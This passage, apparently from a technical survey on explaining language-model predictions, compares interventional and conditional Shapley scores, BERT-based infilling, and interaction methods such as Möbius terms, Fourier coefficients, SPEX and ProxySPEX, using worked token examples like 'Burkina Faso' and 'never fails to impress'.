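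But when two words always occur together, discarding unnatural inputs also discards the evidence of how the model uses each one. If "Burkina" is kept and the other position is filled from random texts, the only natural combination is the full name. The output is then 1 for all four models, and the same is true if "Faso" is kept. If the name is rare, the output with neither word fixed is close to 0, so each word gets a Shapley value of about one half and the interaction is about −1. All four models therefore look like "either suffices", and in the "only A used" model, the ignored word gets half of the credit. This is an extreme case, and more evidence remains when the features are only partly correlated. Still, it supports the defenders' reply that a method cannot show what the model does with half of the name without testing that half alone.

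Kumar and colleagues doubt that this information is worth having, because a model's predictions on unfamiliar inputs are not necessarily relevant to explaining its prediction on a familiar one. This criticism seems weaker for language models than for the tabular models they discuss, because people can type anything into a prompt. They misspell names, leave out words and put cities in the wrong state. A user could write "Seattle, FL", so an interventional score based on it describes the model's behavior on a prompt it could really receive.

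This isn't true of an end-of-text token in the middle of a name. The defenders' reply therefore justifies splitting the pair much better than it justifies the usual masks. A researcher could check how much the mask matters by testing "Burkina" with several stand-ins, such as a misspelling of "Faso", an unrelated word and a blank. If the output stays near 1 each time, "Burkina" is enough to produce it. If the output varies widely, a single score mostly reflects the choice of stand-in. For a text of 500 tokens, leave-one-out scores with five stand-ins would take 2,501 runs instead of 501.

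## The case for filling gaps with likely text

Conditional scoring avoids the need to choose a stand-in. To remove "Faso", a researcher works out which words usually fill that position given the words that remain, runs the model on each version, and averages the outputs, with more weight on the likelier versions. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, made the case for this approach with models of tabular data. Their value function is

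$$v(S) = E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S],$$

the average output over inputs that match the original on every feature in $S$. Interventional scoring drops this condition, so it also counts combinations that rarely or never occur.

### Why the condition matters

Aas and colleagues start from the premise that $v(S)$ should represent the output we would expect if we knew only the features in $S$. If we know that a prompt mentions Palm Coast, we can be fairly sure that it also mentions Florida, and a sensible estimate of the output would use that knowledge. The conditional average uses it, and no other estimate based on the same features has a smaller average squared error. The Shapley value then measures how much each feature changes this best estimate as we learn the features one at a time.

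The model also runs only on realistic inputs. If two models give the same output for every input that can occur, their conditional scores are identical. Nobody can therefore hide a model's discrimination in the way that Slack and co-authors demonstrated.

Aas and colleagues tested several ways of estimating the conditional average. One assumes that the features follow a multivariate normal distribution. Another averages over training examples, giving more weight to those with similar values for the kept features. They compared these methods with Kernel SHAP, a popular method that draws the removed features independently of the kept ones. In a simulation with ten skewed, dependent features, Kernel SHAP's Shapley values had an average error of 1.18, while a combination of the two new methods had an error of 0.20. In a simpler test with three features and a linear model, all the new methods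 were more accurate than Kernel SHAP once the correlation between features exceeded 0.05.

These errors are distances from the exact conditional Shapley values, so the simulations show that ignoring dependence is a bad way to estimate conditional scores. They can't show that conditional scores are the right ones to estimate. But the choice can matter a lot, both in the simulations and in an example with real data on mortgage customers. For one customer, the conditional scores for one group of bank account features added up to the largest increase in the predicted risk of default, while Kernel SHAP's scores for the same group added up to the largest decrease.

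### Replacing a token with BERT's guesses

Averaging over matching examples is harder with text, because few other texts contain exactly the same words except for one. But a language model that predicts masked words can estimate how likely each replacement is. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, used BERT for this. Their method scores a token in four steps:

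1. Mask the token and run BERT, which gives a probability for each of the 30,522 tokens in its vocabulary.
2. Put each candidate into the gap and run the classifier on the completed sentence.
3. Average the classifier's outputs, weighted by BERT's probabilities.
4. Subtract the log odds of this average from the log odds for the original sentence.

Only BERT sees the mask, so the classifier always receives a sentence made of ordinary tokens. If $x_{-i}$ is the sentence without token $i$, and $y$ is the class to be explained, the average in the third step is

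$$p(y \mid x_{-i}) = \sum_{w} p(y \mid w, x_{-i})\, p(w \mid x_{-i}).$$

In one of their examples, a classifier gives "It's also, clearly, great fun." a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowers this to 0.890. The comma would then score about 2.5 in the base-2 log odds that the method uses, which is high for a punctuation mark. BERT's candidates for the gap include "a", which gives a probability of 0.977, and "not", which gives 0.457. But "not" has a weight of only 0.002 because BERT assigns it a low probability. If every candidate had the same effect as "a", the comma's score would be about 0.1.

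For two tokens, the method fills one gap and then uses that guess to fill the other:

$$p(y \mid x_{-i,j}) = \sum_{w}\sum_{u} p(y \mid u, w, x_{-i,j})\, p(u \mid w, x_{-i,j})\, p(w \mid x_{-i,j}).$$

Here $w$ fills position $j$ while both positions are masked, and $u$ fills position $i$ once $w$ is in place. Filling the gaps in sequence matters when the tokens depend on each other. If BERT filled them separately, it could combine half of "Costa Rica" with half of "Burkina Faso" and produce "Costa Faso". An interaction score uses four values: the output for the original sentence, the two single-token averages, and this two-token average.

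The method takes a lot of computation. Kim and colleagues reduced it by ignoring candidates with a probability below 0.00001, which left an average of 791 per gap and barely changed the scores. Scoring every token in a 500-token text would still take about 395,000 runs of the classifier, compared with 501 for leave-one-out scores with a fixed mask. Scoring a single pair of gaps with 791 candidates each would take about 626,000 runs. When they raised the threshold to 0.001, only 33 candidates per gap remained, and the scores still had a correlation of 0.99 with those from the full vocabulary.

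The experiments used sentence classifiers that are now very dated. Those for film reviews were 73% to 86% accurate. The reviews came with human labels for individual words, and a good explanation would presumably give neutral words low scores. Over 500 explanations, neutral words scored 0.053 on average when gaps were filled with BERT's guesses and 0.175 when they were filled with padding. Positive words also appeared more often among the ten highest-scoring tokens with BERT's guesses. These results show that the scores match human expectations better, but they are weaker evidence about what the classifiers used, because a classifier could have learned to rely on a word that people consider neutral.

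The scores also depend on the model that fills the gaps. In another experiment, Kim and colleagues trained BERT further on the film reviews and scored the same classifier again. The score for "film" fell from 0.256 to 0.007, and the score for "movie" fell from 0.631 to 0.321. Since only BERT had changed, it accounts for the whole difference. After training on reviews, BERT probably gave words like "film" a higher probability in those positions and often put them back.

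The same thing can happen to a word that the classifier relies on heavily. In the invented logits for "Her acting never fails to impress", masking "never" lowers the logit from 3 to −3, a change of 6. Suppose a language model fills the gap with "never" 60% of the time, and its other guesses leave the logit at −3. The average logit is then 0.6, so the score for "never" is only 2.4. This score is a reasonable measure of what "never" adds beyond what we could guess from the other words, but it understates how much the output depends on "never".

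### Infilling since BERT

*Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2020) introduced a similar method the same year and noted that a language model's replacements can be grammatical but make no sense for the task, and sometimes aren't even grammatical. Newer language models should make both mistakes much less often, but they would also be better at guessing the removed word, so the problem with "never" could get worse.

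Infilling has not replaced masking. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) compares attribution methods, including one that fills gaps with RoBERTa, but *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* still describes replacing a word with a special token as standard for text.

Researchers also use language models to write counterfactuals, which are edited texts meant to change a classifier's output. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes CREST, a method that masks the important words and has a model rewrite them. It can be hard to write edits that both read naturally and change the output. McAleese and Keane (2024) compared five methods on a BERT classifier in *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*. They found that large language models wrote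 the most natural edits but often failed to change the classifier's decision. Older methods that used the classifier's gradients to choose replacement words changed the decision more often.

A masked diffusion model may not need separate infilling, because it has already learned to treat a mask as missing information. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* therefore moves gradually from the mask's embedding to the actual token's embedding and adds up the gradients along the way. The paper describes this as a path of states that the model was trained on. Because training uses whole tokens and masks, it covers the two ends of the path but probably not the blends in between.

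### The four models get the same scores

Conditional scoring can be applied to the four models of "Burkina Faso" without any infilling, because the likely text is known. With the rest of the sentence held fixed, let $p$ now stand for the share of texts that contain both words. The others contain neither. If we keep only A, every matching text also contains B, so the model's output is 1. The same is true if we keep only B. If we keep neither word, a share $p$ of the texts gives an output of 1 and the rest give 0. Therefore, for every model,

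$$v(A) = v(B) = v(\text{both}) = 1, \qquad v(\text{neither}) = p.$$

Whichever word we add first raises the expected output by $1-p$, and the other word adds nothing, so each word's Shapley value is $(1-p)/2$. The interaction is $1 - 1 - 1 + p = -(1-p)$. If 20% of the texts contain the name, each Shapley value is 0.4 and the interaction is −0.8. Both leave-one-out scores are zero.

These numbers are the same for a model that needs both words and a model that ignores B. The negative interaction correctly indicates that either word is enough to predict the output, but this redundancy is in the data and may not be in the model. Conditional scores depend only on a model's outputs on realistic text, where the four models have the same outputs. This protects the scores from strange behavior on unnatural inputs, but it also prevents them from distinguishing these models.

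The dependence doesn't have to be perfect for this to happen. Suppose the model returns 1 when A is present and ignores B, but B sometimes appears without A. Then $v(A)$ and $v(\text{both})$ are still 1, $v(B)$ is the probability of A given B, and $v(\text{neither})$ is the overall probability of A. The interaction is

$$1 - 1 - P(A \mid B) + P(A) = -\bigl[P(A \mid B) - P(A)\bigr].$$

So it measures how much seeing B raises the probability of A, with the sign reversed. It is zero only if the words are independent.

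Rozenfeld objects to giving credit to a word that the model ignores, but notes that doing so doesn't break the rules of the Shapley value. Those rules require a score of zero for a feature that never changes $v$, and here B changes $v$ even though it never changes the model's output.

### When the data matters more than the model

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on what the scores are for. They ran one experiment in which the goal was to understand a particular model, and another in which the model was only a means of learning about the world.

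In the first, they trained a logistic regression on loans from the lending site LendingClub to predict which borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with the average value. If the scores identify what an applicant should change, the predicted log odds of default should fall quickly. The log odds fell much further with interventional scores than with conditional ones.

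The setup almost guarantees this. For a linear model with weight $\beta_i$ and average $\mu_i$, the interventional Shapley value is

$$\phi_i = \beta_i(x_i - \mu_i).$$

The log odds of a logistic regression are linear in its features, so a feature's interventional score is exactly how much they fall when that feature is set to its average. No other ranking of the features could lower the log odds more. The experiment illustrates well what interventional scores measure, but it doesn't test whether applicants could change one feature while keeping the others the same.

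For the other experiment, Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes from patients with acute myeloid leukemia, a blood cancer. They picked 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response by summing the activity of these genes and adding random noise. Then they fitted a Lasso model and checked how many of the 40 genes ranked near the top under each scoring method. More of them did with conditional scores than with interventional scores. If Lasso selects the wrong gene from a correlated group, the right one still receives some credit under conditional scoring but none under interventional scoring.

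This advantage depended on how the model spread its weights. Chen and colleagues repeated the test with Elastic Net, which spreads weight across correlated genes. Its interventional scores found more of the 40 genes than Lasso's did, and worked about as well as Lasso's conditional scores. Fitting Elastic Net took seconds, while preparing the conditional scores took six hours on a laptop. Conditional scoring may therefore be unnecessary for a biologist who can choose the model, but someone explaining an existing language model doesn't have that choice.

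Conditional scores can even credit a feature that isn't an input to the model. Chen and colleagues used health survey data on 25,535 people to predict deaths within five years, with a linear model that didn't use body mass index. When they scored body mass index along with the model's inputs, it received credit because it is correlated with them, and the other features became less important. This could help an auditor find out whether a model uses proxies for a sensitive feature, although Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a plain correlation analysis could also do this.

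### Separating the model from the data

Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023), in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, disagree that conditional scores are true only to the data, since they also depend on the model's outputs. They propose splitting each score into two parts so that nobody has to choose. Suppose we already know the features in $S$ and then add feature $i$. Its contribution is the sum of

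$$\text{interventional part} = E[f(x_S, x_i, X_R) \mid x_S] - E[f(X) \mid x_S],$$

$$\text{dependent part} = E[f(x_S, x_i, X_R) \mid x_S, x_i] - E[f(x_S, x_i, X_R) \mid x_S],$$

where $X_R$ stands for the features that are still unknown. The interventional part puts $x_i$ into the input without changing our guesses about the unknown features. The dependent part is the effect of then updating those guesses. Averaging each part over all orders of adding the features gives two numbers that add up to the conditional Shapley value.

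Michiels and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts heart attacks from a high heart rate and ignores obesity. Each condition affects half of the patients, and the two features have the same value in 70% of cases. For a patient with both, heart rate gets a conditional score of 0.4, all of it interventional, and obesity gets 0.1, all of it dependent. They think the patient should see obesity's score, because losing weight could lower the heart rate. That advice requires obesity to affect heart rate, which the correlation alone doesn't show. They agree that causal information would be better but say it is often unavailable.

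The same calculation for "Burkina Faso" distinguishes all four models. If A comes second, B already implies that A is present, so both parts are zero. If A comes first, the interventional part is $(1-p)$ times the model's output on a text with A alone. The averages for $p = 0.2$ are below, with the value for A first in each pair.

| Model | Conditional Shapley | Interventional part | Dependent part |
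|---|---|---|---|
| either suffices | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.4 | 0, 0 |
| both needed | 0.4, 0.4 | 0, 0 | 0.4, 0.4 |
| only A used | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4, 0 | 0, 0.4 |
| weight split | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.2 |

In "only A used", the split correctly shows that B has no effect of its own. Michiels and colleagues prove that a feature the model ignores always has an interventional part of zero. But a feature the model uses can also have an interventional part of zero. In "both needed", this is true of both words, so a reader could wrongly conclude that the model uses neither. The ordinary interventional Shapley values for this model would be 0.4 each.

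The split also gives up some realism. Its interventional part depends on the model's output for "Burkina" without "Faso", the unnatural input that conditional scoring was meant to avoid.

Michiels and colleagues tested the interventional part with a linear model of house prices in Boston. They changed the values of the features that lowered a town's predicted price most according to each method, then measured the average rise in the prediction across 200 towns. Ordinary interventional Shapley values gave the largest rise when the new values were overall averages, while the interventional part did best when they were averages for towns with similar values on the unchanged features. They note that both results follow from the formulas for linear models. The differences were less clear for a random forest, a nonlinear model.

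König and colleagues score groups of features by how much of the variation in an outcome they explain. Their method, DIP, splits the difference between the groups' joint score and the sum of their separate scores into interaction and dependence. It first fits the best predictor that adds the groups' separate effects. Any further variation that the best unrestricted predictor explains counts as interaction, and the rest of the difference comes from dependence.

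In one example from König and colleagues, students get 4 points for doing their homework and 4 for studying at least ten hours. Half of the students do each, and 75% do both or neither. Each feature alone explains a variance of 9, but the two together explain only 12, which is 6 less than the sum. Because the points for each are added together, DIP attributes the whole −6 to dependence. König and colleagues then change the rule so that doing either one earns full points. Each feature alone still explains 9, but together they now explain 15. DIP attributes −6 to dependence and +3 to interaction.

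The +3 is positive, although either feature can substitute for the other under this rule, because DIP measures interaction as a variance, which can't be negative. It therefore measures how much the interaction matters but not whether it is synergy or redundancy. The four-term formula gives −8 when applied to the outputs themselves. DIP also describes the best predictor of the data, not a particular model. For "Burkina Faso", a predictor that adds separate effects fits every text perfectly, so the interaction under DIP would be zero and dependence would account for all of the overlap. That describes the texts accurately, but the result would be the same for all four models.

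Chen and colleagues suggest avoiding the conflict by rewriting a model's inputs as independent factors, for which interventional and conditional scores agree. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) does something similar for scores that measure how well features predict an outcome. It transforms dependent features into disentangled ones and measures the importance of each. For "Burkina Faso", the only factor would be whether the name appears. That factor would get all the credit, but the two words would no longer have separate scores.

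## The case for reporting interactions

A researcher can score "Burkina" and "Faso" individually and report their joint effect as a separate number, rather than merging the two words into one factor. Supporters of this approach argue that single-token scores mislead because they can only include a joint effect by dividing it between the words. If either word alone is enough to produce the output, the divided scores don't show that.

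Researchers who report interactions still have to choose how to remove a token. The interaction formulas work with any value function, including a conditional one, but the methods for long texts described below all replace removed tokens with fixed stand-ins.

### Möbius terms

The Möbius transform writes a model's output as a sum of joint effects. Let $S$ be the set of features kept, as in ProxySPEX. Then

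$$v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} m(T), \qquad m(T) = \sum_{L \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|L|}\, v(L).$$

The term $m(T)$ contributes only when every feature in $T$ is present, so researchers also call it an AND interaction. *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (Li and Zhang, 2023) gives the example of "take it easy", which means "calm down" only if all three words are present. For a single word, $m$ is the effect of adding it to the fully masked text. For a pair, it is the familiar four-term formula with everything else masked. For three words, it is their joint effect minus the three single-word terms and the three pair terms.

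In the invented logits for "Her acting never fails to impress", "never" has a term of −1, "fails" −2, and the pair +4. A reader who sees all three can tell that each word is negative alone but the combination is positive.

The Shapley value divides each of these terms equally among the words involved. "Never" gets all of its own −1, half of the 4 it shares with "fails", half of the −3 it shares with "impress", and a third of the 6 shared by all three words. The total is −1 + 2 − 1.5 + 2 = 1.5, the same as before.

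This also explains why Shapley values could not distinguish two of the models of "Burkina Faso". In "either suffices", each word has a term of 1 and the pair has a term of −1, so each word's Shapley value is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. In "both needed", each word has a term of 0 and the pair has a term of 1, so each word's value is 0 + 1/2 = 1/2. Dividing the pair's term between the words removes the difference between the models, so the simplest remedy is to report that term separately.

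### Fourier coefficients and the Banzhaf interaction

The methods for long texts search for a different set of numbers, the Fourier coefficients:

$$F(T) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{S \subseteq N} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, v(S), \qquad v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq N} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, F(T).$$

The sign is positive when the text keeps an even number of the features in $T$ and negative when it keeps an odd number. The coefficient for the empty set is the average output. Every other coefficient is half the difference between the average output in the even case and the average output in the odd case.

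A Möbius term uses only texts in which everything outside $T$ is masked, while a Fourier coefficient uses every possible mask. Kang and colleagues prefer the Fourier form because small errors in the outputs cause only small errors in the coefficients. A Fourier coefficient is an average, so independent errors partly cancel, whereas they accumulate in a Möbius term because it adds and subtracts outputs without dividing by their number.

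Fourier coefficients convert easily to Banzhaf interactions. The Banzhaf interaction of $T$ is its joint effect averaged over every set $R$ of other features:

$$I^B(T) = \frac{1}{2^{\,n-|T|}} \sum_{R \subseteq N \setminus T}\ \sum_{L \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|L|}\, v(R \cup L).$$

Every set $S$ splits in exactly one way into a part inside $T$, which is $L = S \cap T$, and a part outside it, which is $R$. The double sum therefore visits each $S$ once. The sign $(-1)^{|T|-|L|}$ equals $(-1)^{|T|}(-1)^{|S \cap T|}$, so

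$$I^B(T) = \frac{(-1)^{|T|}}{2^{\,n-|T|}} \sum_{S \subseteq N} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, v(S) = (-2)^{|T|} F(T).$$

The multiplier is −2 for one feature, 4 for two and −8 for three. The conversion table in the appendix of Butler and colleagues instead gives −2F(T) for Banzhaf interactions of every size, which is correct only for single features. For "never" and "fails", F is 1.75, and four times this is 7, which matches the value computed directly from the logits. The printed formula would give −3.5, and the negative sign would make a double negative look like redundancy. The printed formula is probably a misprint, because the appendix credits the conversion to Kang and colleagues, who derive $(-2)^{|T|}F(T)$.

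In *SPEX*, $S$ lists the masked features, so the coefficients for one or three features have the opposite signs from those in the other paper, while the coefficients for pairs have the same signs. Combining formulas from the two papers requires adjusting for this difference.

| Words | Möbius term | Fourier coefficient | Banzhaf score |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | −0.25 | |
| never | −1 | −0.5 | 1 |
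| fails | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| impress | 2 | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| never, fails | 4 | 1.75 | 7 |
| never, impress | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| fails, impress | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| all three | 6 | −0.75 | 6 |

### How SPEX searches a long text

A text of 500 tokens has more than 20 million groups of three. Methods that list every group up to a chosen size become too slow, and Kang and colleagues put the practical limit at about 20 features. SPEX avoids listing every group by assuming that only a few interactions are large and that most of these involve few features. It then finds the large interactions using ideas from error-correcting codes.

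The three-word sentence illustrates the idea. Each word gets a two-bit label, 01 for "never", 10 for "fails" and 11 for "impress". Each of the four possible two-bit strings then defines a masked text, which keeps a word if its label and the string both have a 1 in an odd number of positions. The text that keeps nothing has a logit of 0, the one that keeps "never" and "impress" has −2, the one that keeps "fails" and "impress" has −3, and the one that keeps "never" and "fails" has 1.

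Four readings can't determine eight coefficients, so they give only four sums of two coefficients each. One of these sums is (0 + 2 + 3 + 1)/4 = 1.5, which is F(never, fails) + F(impress), or 1.75 − 0.25. These two coefficients are in the same sum because the labels of "never" and "fails" add up, without carrying, to the label of "impress". Signal engineers call this aliasing. It does little harm if one coefficient in a sum is much larger than the other, since the sum is then close to the larger one, but we still don't know which words that coefficient belongs to.

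To find out, SPEX repeats the masks with some words switched, so that each is kept where it was masked before and masked where it was kept. Switching "never" reverses the sign of every coefficient that involves "never" and leaves the others unchanged. In the example, switching "never" changes the sum from 1.5 to −2, switching "fails" also gives −2, and switching "impress" gives 2. The large coefficient must therefore involve "never" and "fails" but not "impress". The size of the sum varies between 1.5 and 2 because the sum also includes the smaller coefficient.

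This saves nothing with three words, which have only eight possible masks. It helps in a long text if we switch groups of words instead of one word at a time. The sign then changes exactly when the interaction includes an odd number of words from the group. SPEX takes its groups from a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code. About $5\log_2 n$ groups are enough to identify an interaction of up to five features. The basic decoder works when the number of features plus the number of wrong signs is at most five, so it can still identify a pair when three signs are wrong.

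The full method uses eight-bit labels, which sort all the interactions into 256 sums, and it does this with three independent sets of labels. After identifying an interaction, SPEX estimates its coefficient and subtracts it from the sums that contain it. A sum that previously mixed two large coefficients may now contain only one, which the decoder can identify in turn. The search stops when it finds nothing new. The surrogate is then

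$$\hat v(S) = \sum_{T \in \mathcal{K}} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, \hat F(T),$$

where $\mathcal{K}$ is the short list of interactions it found. The number of model runs grows slowly with length, from 21,504 for an input of 12 to 36 features to 43,008 for one of about 1,000 to 2,000.

### What SPEX found

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on 160 film reviews and 100 questions each from HotpotQA and DROP. HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and DROP questions require counting, sorting or arithmetic based on a paragraph. DistilBERT, a small encoder, classified the reviews, and Llama 3.2 3B answered the questions. The features were sentences in HotpotQA and words in the other two datasets. To mask a feature, the researchers replaced it with the token for unknown words.

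The table gives R², the share of variation in the output across randomly masked inputs that a surrogate predicts. The additive methods give each feature one score and sum the scores.

| Data | Input length | Best additive method | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 words | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Film reviews | 256–511 words | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| DROP | 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.58 |
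| DROP | 512–1,023 words | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | 0.63 |

Interactions improved the predictions in every row, but by less on the longest inputs. SPEX did not always score highest when listing every interaction was still computationally feasible. On HotpotQA inputs of 16 to 31 sentences, a method that fitted every interaction of up to three sentences reached 0.72, compared with 0.67 for SPEX. On the longest reviews, which had more than 1,000 words, SPEX used only 82 terms on average.

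An illustration in the paper shows a surrogate for "Her acting never fails to impress". The single-word terms are −0.45 for "never", −0.61 for "fails", −0.01 for "to" and +0.37 for "impress". The interaction terms are +0.70 for "never" and "fails", −0.53 for "never" and "impress", and +0.97 for "never", "fails" and "impress" together. If each term counts only when all its words are present, the full sentence scores 0.44 and the sentence without "never" scores −0.25. The positive interaction terms express the double negative, a clear case of synergy.

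In HotpotQA, synergy occurs between whole sentences. One question asks what day of the week a magazine comes out, identifying it only as the one that nominated the actor George Rainsford for an award in 2017. One sentence connects Rainsford with the TV Choice Awards, another describes *TV Choice* as a magazine, and a third says it goes on sale on Tuesdays. Human annotators had marked these three sentences as necessary, and SPEX identified the same three, out of 128, as the strongest three-way interaction.

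Kang and colleagues tested a vision-language model on a photograph it had described as a dog playing with a basketball. They divided the photograph into 48 patches and masked patches by blurring them. Patches of the dog interacted positively with patches of the ball, while patches showing different parts of the dog interacted negatively with each other. Kang and colleagues interpret the negative scores as redundancy, because the parts of the dog together contributed less than the sum of their separate effects. This fits the idea that one part of a dog is often enough to recognize it, but the scores alone do not show that the model learned this from parts of dogs appearing together.

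A negative interaction can also mean that features reinforce each other's harmful effect. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model gave the wrong answer 92% of the time. SPEX found a negative interaction among the two occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". The value function measured support for the correct answer, so the combination pushed the model toward the wrong one. *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) calls the same interaction a synergy. It reports that replacing "trolley" with a synonym made little difference, but replacing all four words reduced the failure rate to almost zero. The replacement test is stronger evidence than the score because the reworded prompts contain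 no masks.

### ProxySPEX

SPEX takes about 20,000 model runs for an input of 100 features, which is a lot of computation for a large model. ProxySPEX reduces the number of runs by assuming that large interactions are hierarchical. If three words have a large joint coefficient, pairs and single words from the same group usually have large coefficients too.

Butler and colleagues measure this with the direct subset rate. They list the feature groups with the largest Fourier coefficients, remove one feature at a time from each group, and check what fraction of the resulting smaller groups are also on the list. The rate is the average of these fractions. Suppose the list contains the empty set, {1}, {2} and {1, 3}. The first three each score 1, the empty set by definition. {1, 3} scores 1/2 because {3} is not on the list. The rate is therefore (1 + 1 + 1 + 1/2)/4, or 7/8. For film reviews and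 image captions, the rate was consistently above 80%.

This supports the assumption, but the measure is easy to satisfy because a single word passes whenever the empty set is on the list. If single words made up half of the list and all passed, an overall rate of 80% would mean that 60% of the larger groups passed. Butler and colleagues also report a stricter measure, which requires every smaller group to be on the list. The rate on this measure falls somewhat as the list grows, but they still interpret it as strong support for hierarchy.

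ProxySPEX keeps or masks each feature at random with equal probability, so it doesn't need designed masks, and records the model's output. It then fits gradient boosted trees, a series of decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors left by the earlier ones. A tree might split first on whether "never" is present and then, within each branch, on whether "fails" is present. Such trees suit hierarchical interactions because a split on one word leads naturally to a split on a word that interacts with it.

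The next step is to extract the Fourier coefficients from the trees, which requires no further runs of the language model. Suppose a tree splits on feature $i$. Let $F_0$ be the coefficients of the branch where $i$ is masked and $F_1$ those of the branch where it is present. For every set $T$ of other features, the combined coefficients are

$$F(T) = \frac{F_0(T) + F_1(T)}{2}, \qquad F(T \cup \{i\}) = \frac{F_0(T) - F_1(T)}{2}.$$

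One tree for "either suffices" returns 1 if A is present. If A is masked, it returns 1 if B is present and 0 if B is masked. The branch that checks B has coefficients of 0.5 for the empty set and −0.5 for B, and the other branch has only a coefficient of 1 for the empty set. Combining the branches gives 0.75 for the empty set and −0.25 for each of A, B and the pair. Multiplying the pair's coefficient by four gives −1, the correct interaction, even though the tree checks B in only one branch.

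ProxySPEX sums the coefficients across all the trees and keeps only the largest. About 200 were enough to preserve most of the accuracy in the film and caption tasks. A final regression then adjusts the coefficients to fit the recorded outputs if this improves the predictions.

Butler and colleagues tested the method on longer inputs than many in the first study. They used film reviews and DROP paragraphs of 256 to 512 words, HotpotQA inputs of 64 to 128 sentences, and image-caption pairs with 60 to 85 patches and words. DistilBERT classified the reviews, and CLIP, a model that compares images with text, scored the captions. A Llama model answered the DROP and HotpotQA questions, but it is unclear which one, because the main text lists two models with 8 billion parameters and the appendix lists one with 3 billion.

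With the same number of masks, ProxySPEX predicted the outputs about 15% to 25% better than an additive surrogate fitted with Lasso. On film reviews and captions, it needed about a tenth as many model runs as SPEX to reach the same accuracy. It was only about three times faster on the reviews and five times faster on the captions, because fitting the trees also takes time. When Butler and colleagues masked the features that each method ranked as most influential, masking ProxySPEX's choices changed the output over 20% more than masking Lasso's. With this number of masks, SPEX beat Lasso only on the film reviews.

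### When several tokens can replace each other

Pairwise interactions become harder to interpret when a text states the same information more than twice. Suppose a text contains $m$ interchangeable copies of a clue, and the value function is 1 if at least one copy remains and 0 if none does.

In a Shapley computation, the copy that comes first raises the output to 1 and the others add nothing. Each copy is equally likely to come first, so each gets a Shapley value of $1/m$. The leave-one-out scores are all zero.

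For a pair of copies, the four-term formula gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 if every other copy is masked. If any other copy remains, all four readings are 1 and the formula gives 0. The two indices differ only in how much weight they give to the case with no other copies. The Shapley weight is $0!\,(m-2)!/(m-1)! = 1/(m-1)$. The Banzhaf weight is $1/2^{m-2}$, since this is one of $2^{m-2}$ equally weighted sets. Therefore

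$$I^{\text{Shapley}}_{ij} = -\frac{1}{m-1}, \qquad I^{\text{Banzhaf}}_{ij} = -\frac{1}{2^{\,m-2}}.$$

| Copies | Shapley value of each | Shapley interaction of a pair | Banzhaf interaction of a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 0.33 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 0.2 | −0.25 | −0.125 |
| 10 | 0.1 | −0.11 | −0.004 |

Adding copies increases the redundancy but moves each pair's score closer to zero. With ten copies, a reader who looked only at the strongest Banzhaf interactions would almost certainly miss these pairs.

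Möbius terms don't shrink in this way, but there are many of them. For three copies, each single copy has a term of +1, each pair has −1 and the group of three has +1, so the total is 3 − 3 + 1 = 1. The pairs subtract what the single terms count twice, and the last term adds back what the pairs subtract once too often. In general, a group of $k$ copies has a term of $(-1)^{k+1}$, and $m$ copies require $2^m - 1$ terms, or 1,023 for ten copies.

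A positive three-way term can therefore come from pure redundancy. The same +1 appears when all three words are necessary, but then the single and pair terms are all zero. Readers need those smaller terms to tell the two cases apart.

Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to an image classifier to find training images that jointly influenced a prediction. For training images of the correct class, they labeled positive Möbius terms synergistic and negative ones redundant, both for pairs and for groups of three. This rule would label three interchangeable images synergistic, although they are redundant, because their three-way term would be positive. Butler and colleagues call the rule a heuristic and point out that one pair labeled synergistic consists of redundant bird images. They attribute the mislabeling to strong interactions with other images.

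### OR interactions

Li and Zhang describe the same redundancy more briefly. In "I think this movie is boring and disappointing", either "boring" or "disappointing" is enough to make the review negative. They define an OR interaction as an effect that applies if at least one feature in the group is present:

$$v(S) = m_{\text{OR}}(\emptyset) + \sum_{T \cap S \neq \emptyset} m_{\text{OR}}(T), \qquad m_{\text{OR}}(T) = -\sum_{L \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|L|}\, v(N \setminus L) \ \text{ for } T \neq \emptyset.$$

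The calculation for OR interactions resembles the one for AND interactions, but it starts with the full text and removes features instead of starting with the masked text and adding them. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* notes that an OR interaction is a particular kind of AND interaction; the two are related by swapping what counts as present and what counts as masked.

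For $m$ interchangeable copies, masking fewer than all of them changes nothing, so the OR terms for smaller groups are all zero. The only nonzero term is +1 for the whole group. For ten copies, this one OR term replaces 1,023 AND terms, and it simply means that any one of the tokens is enough.

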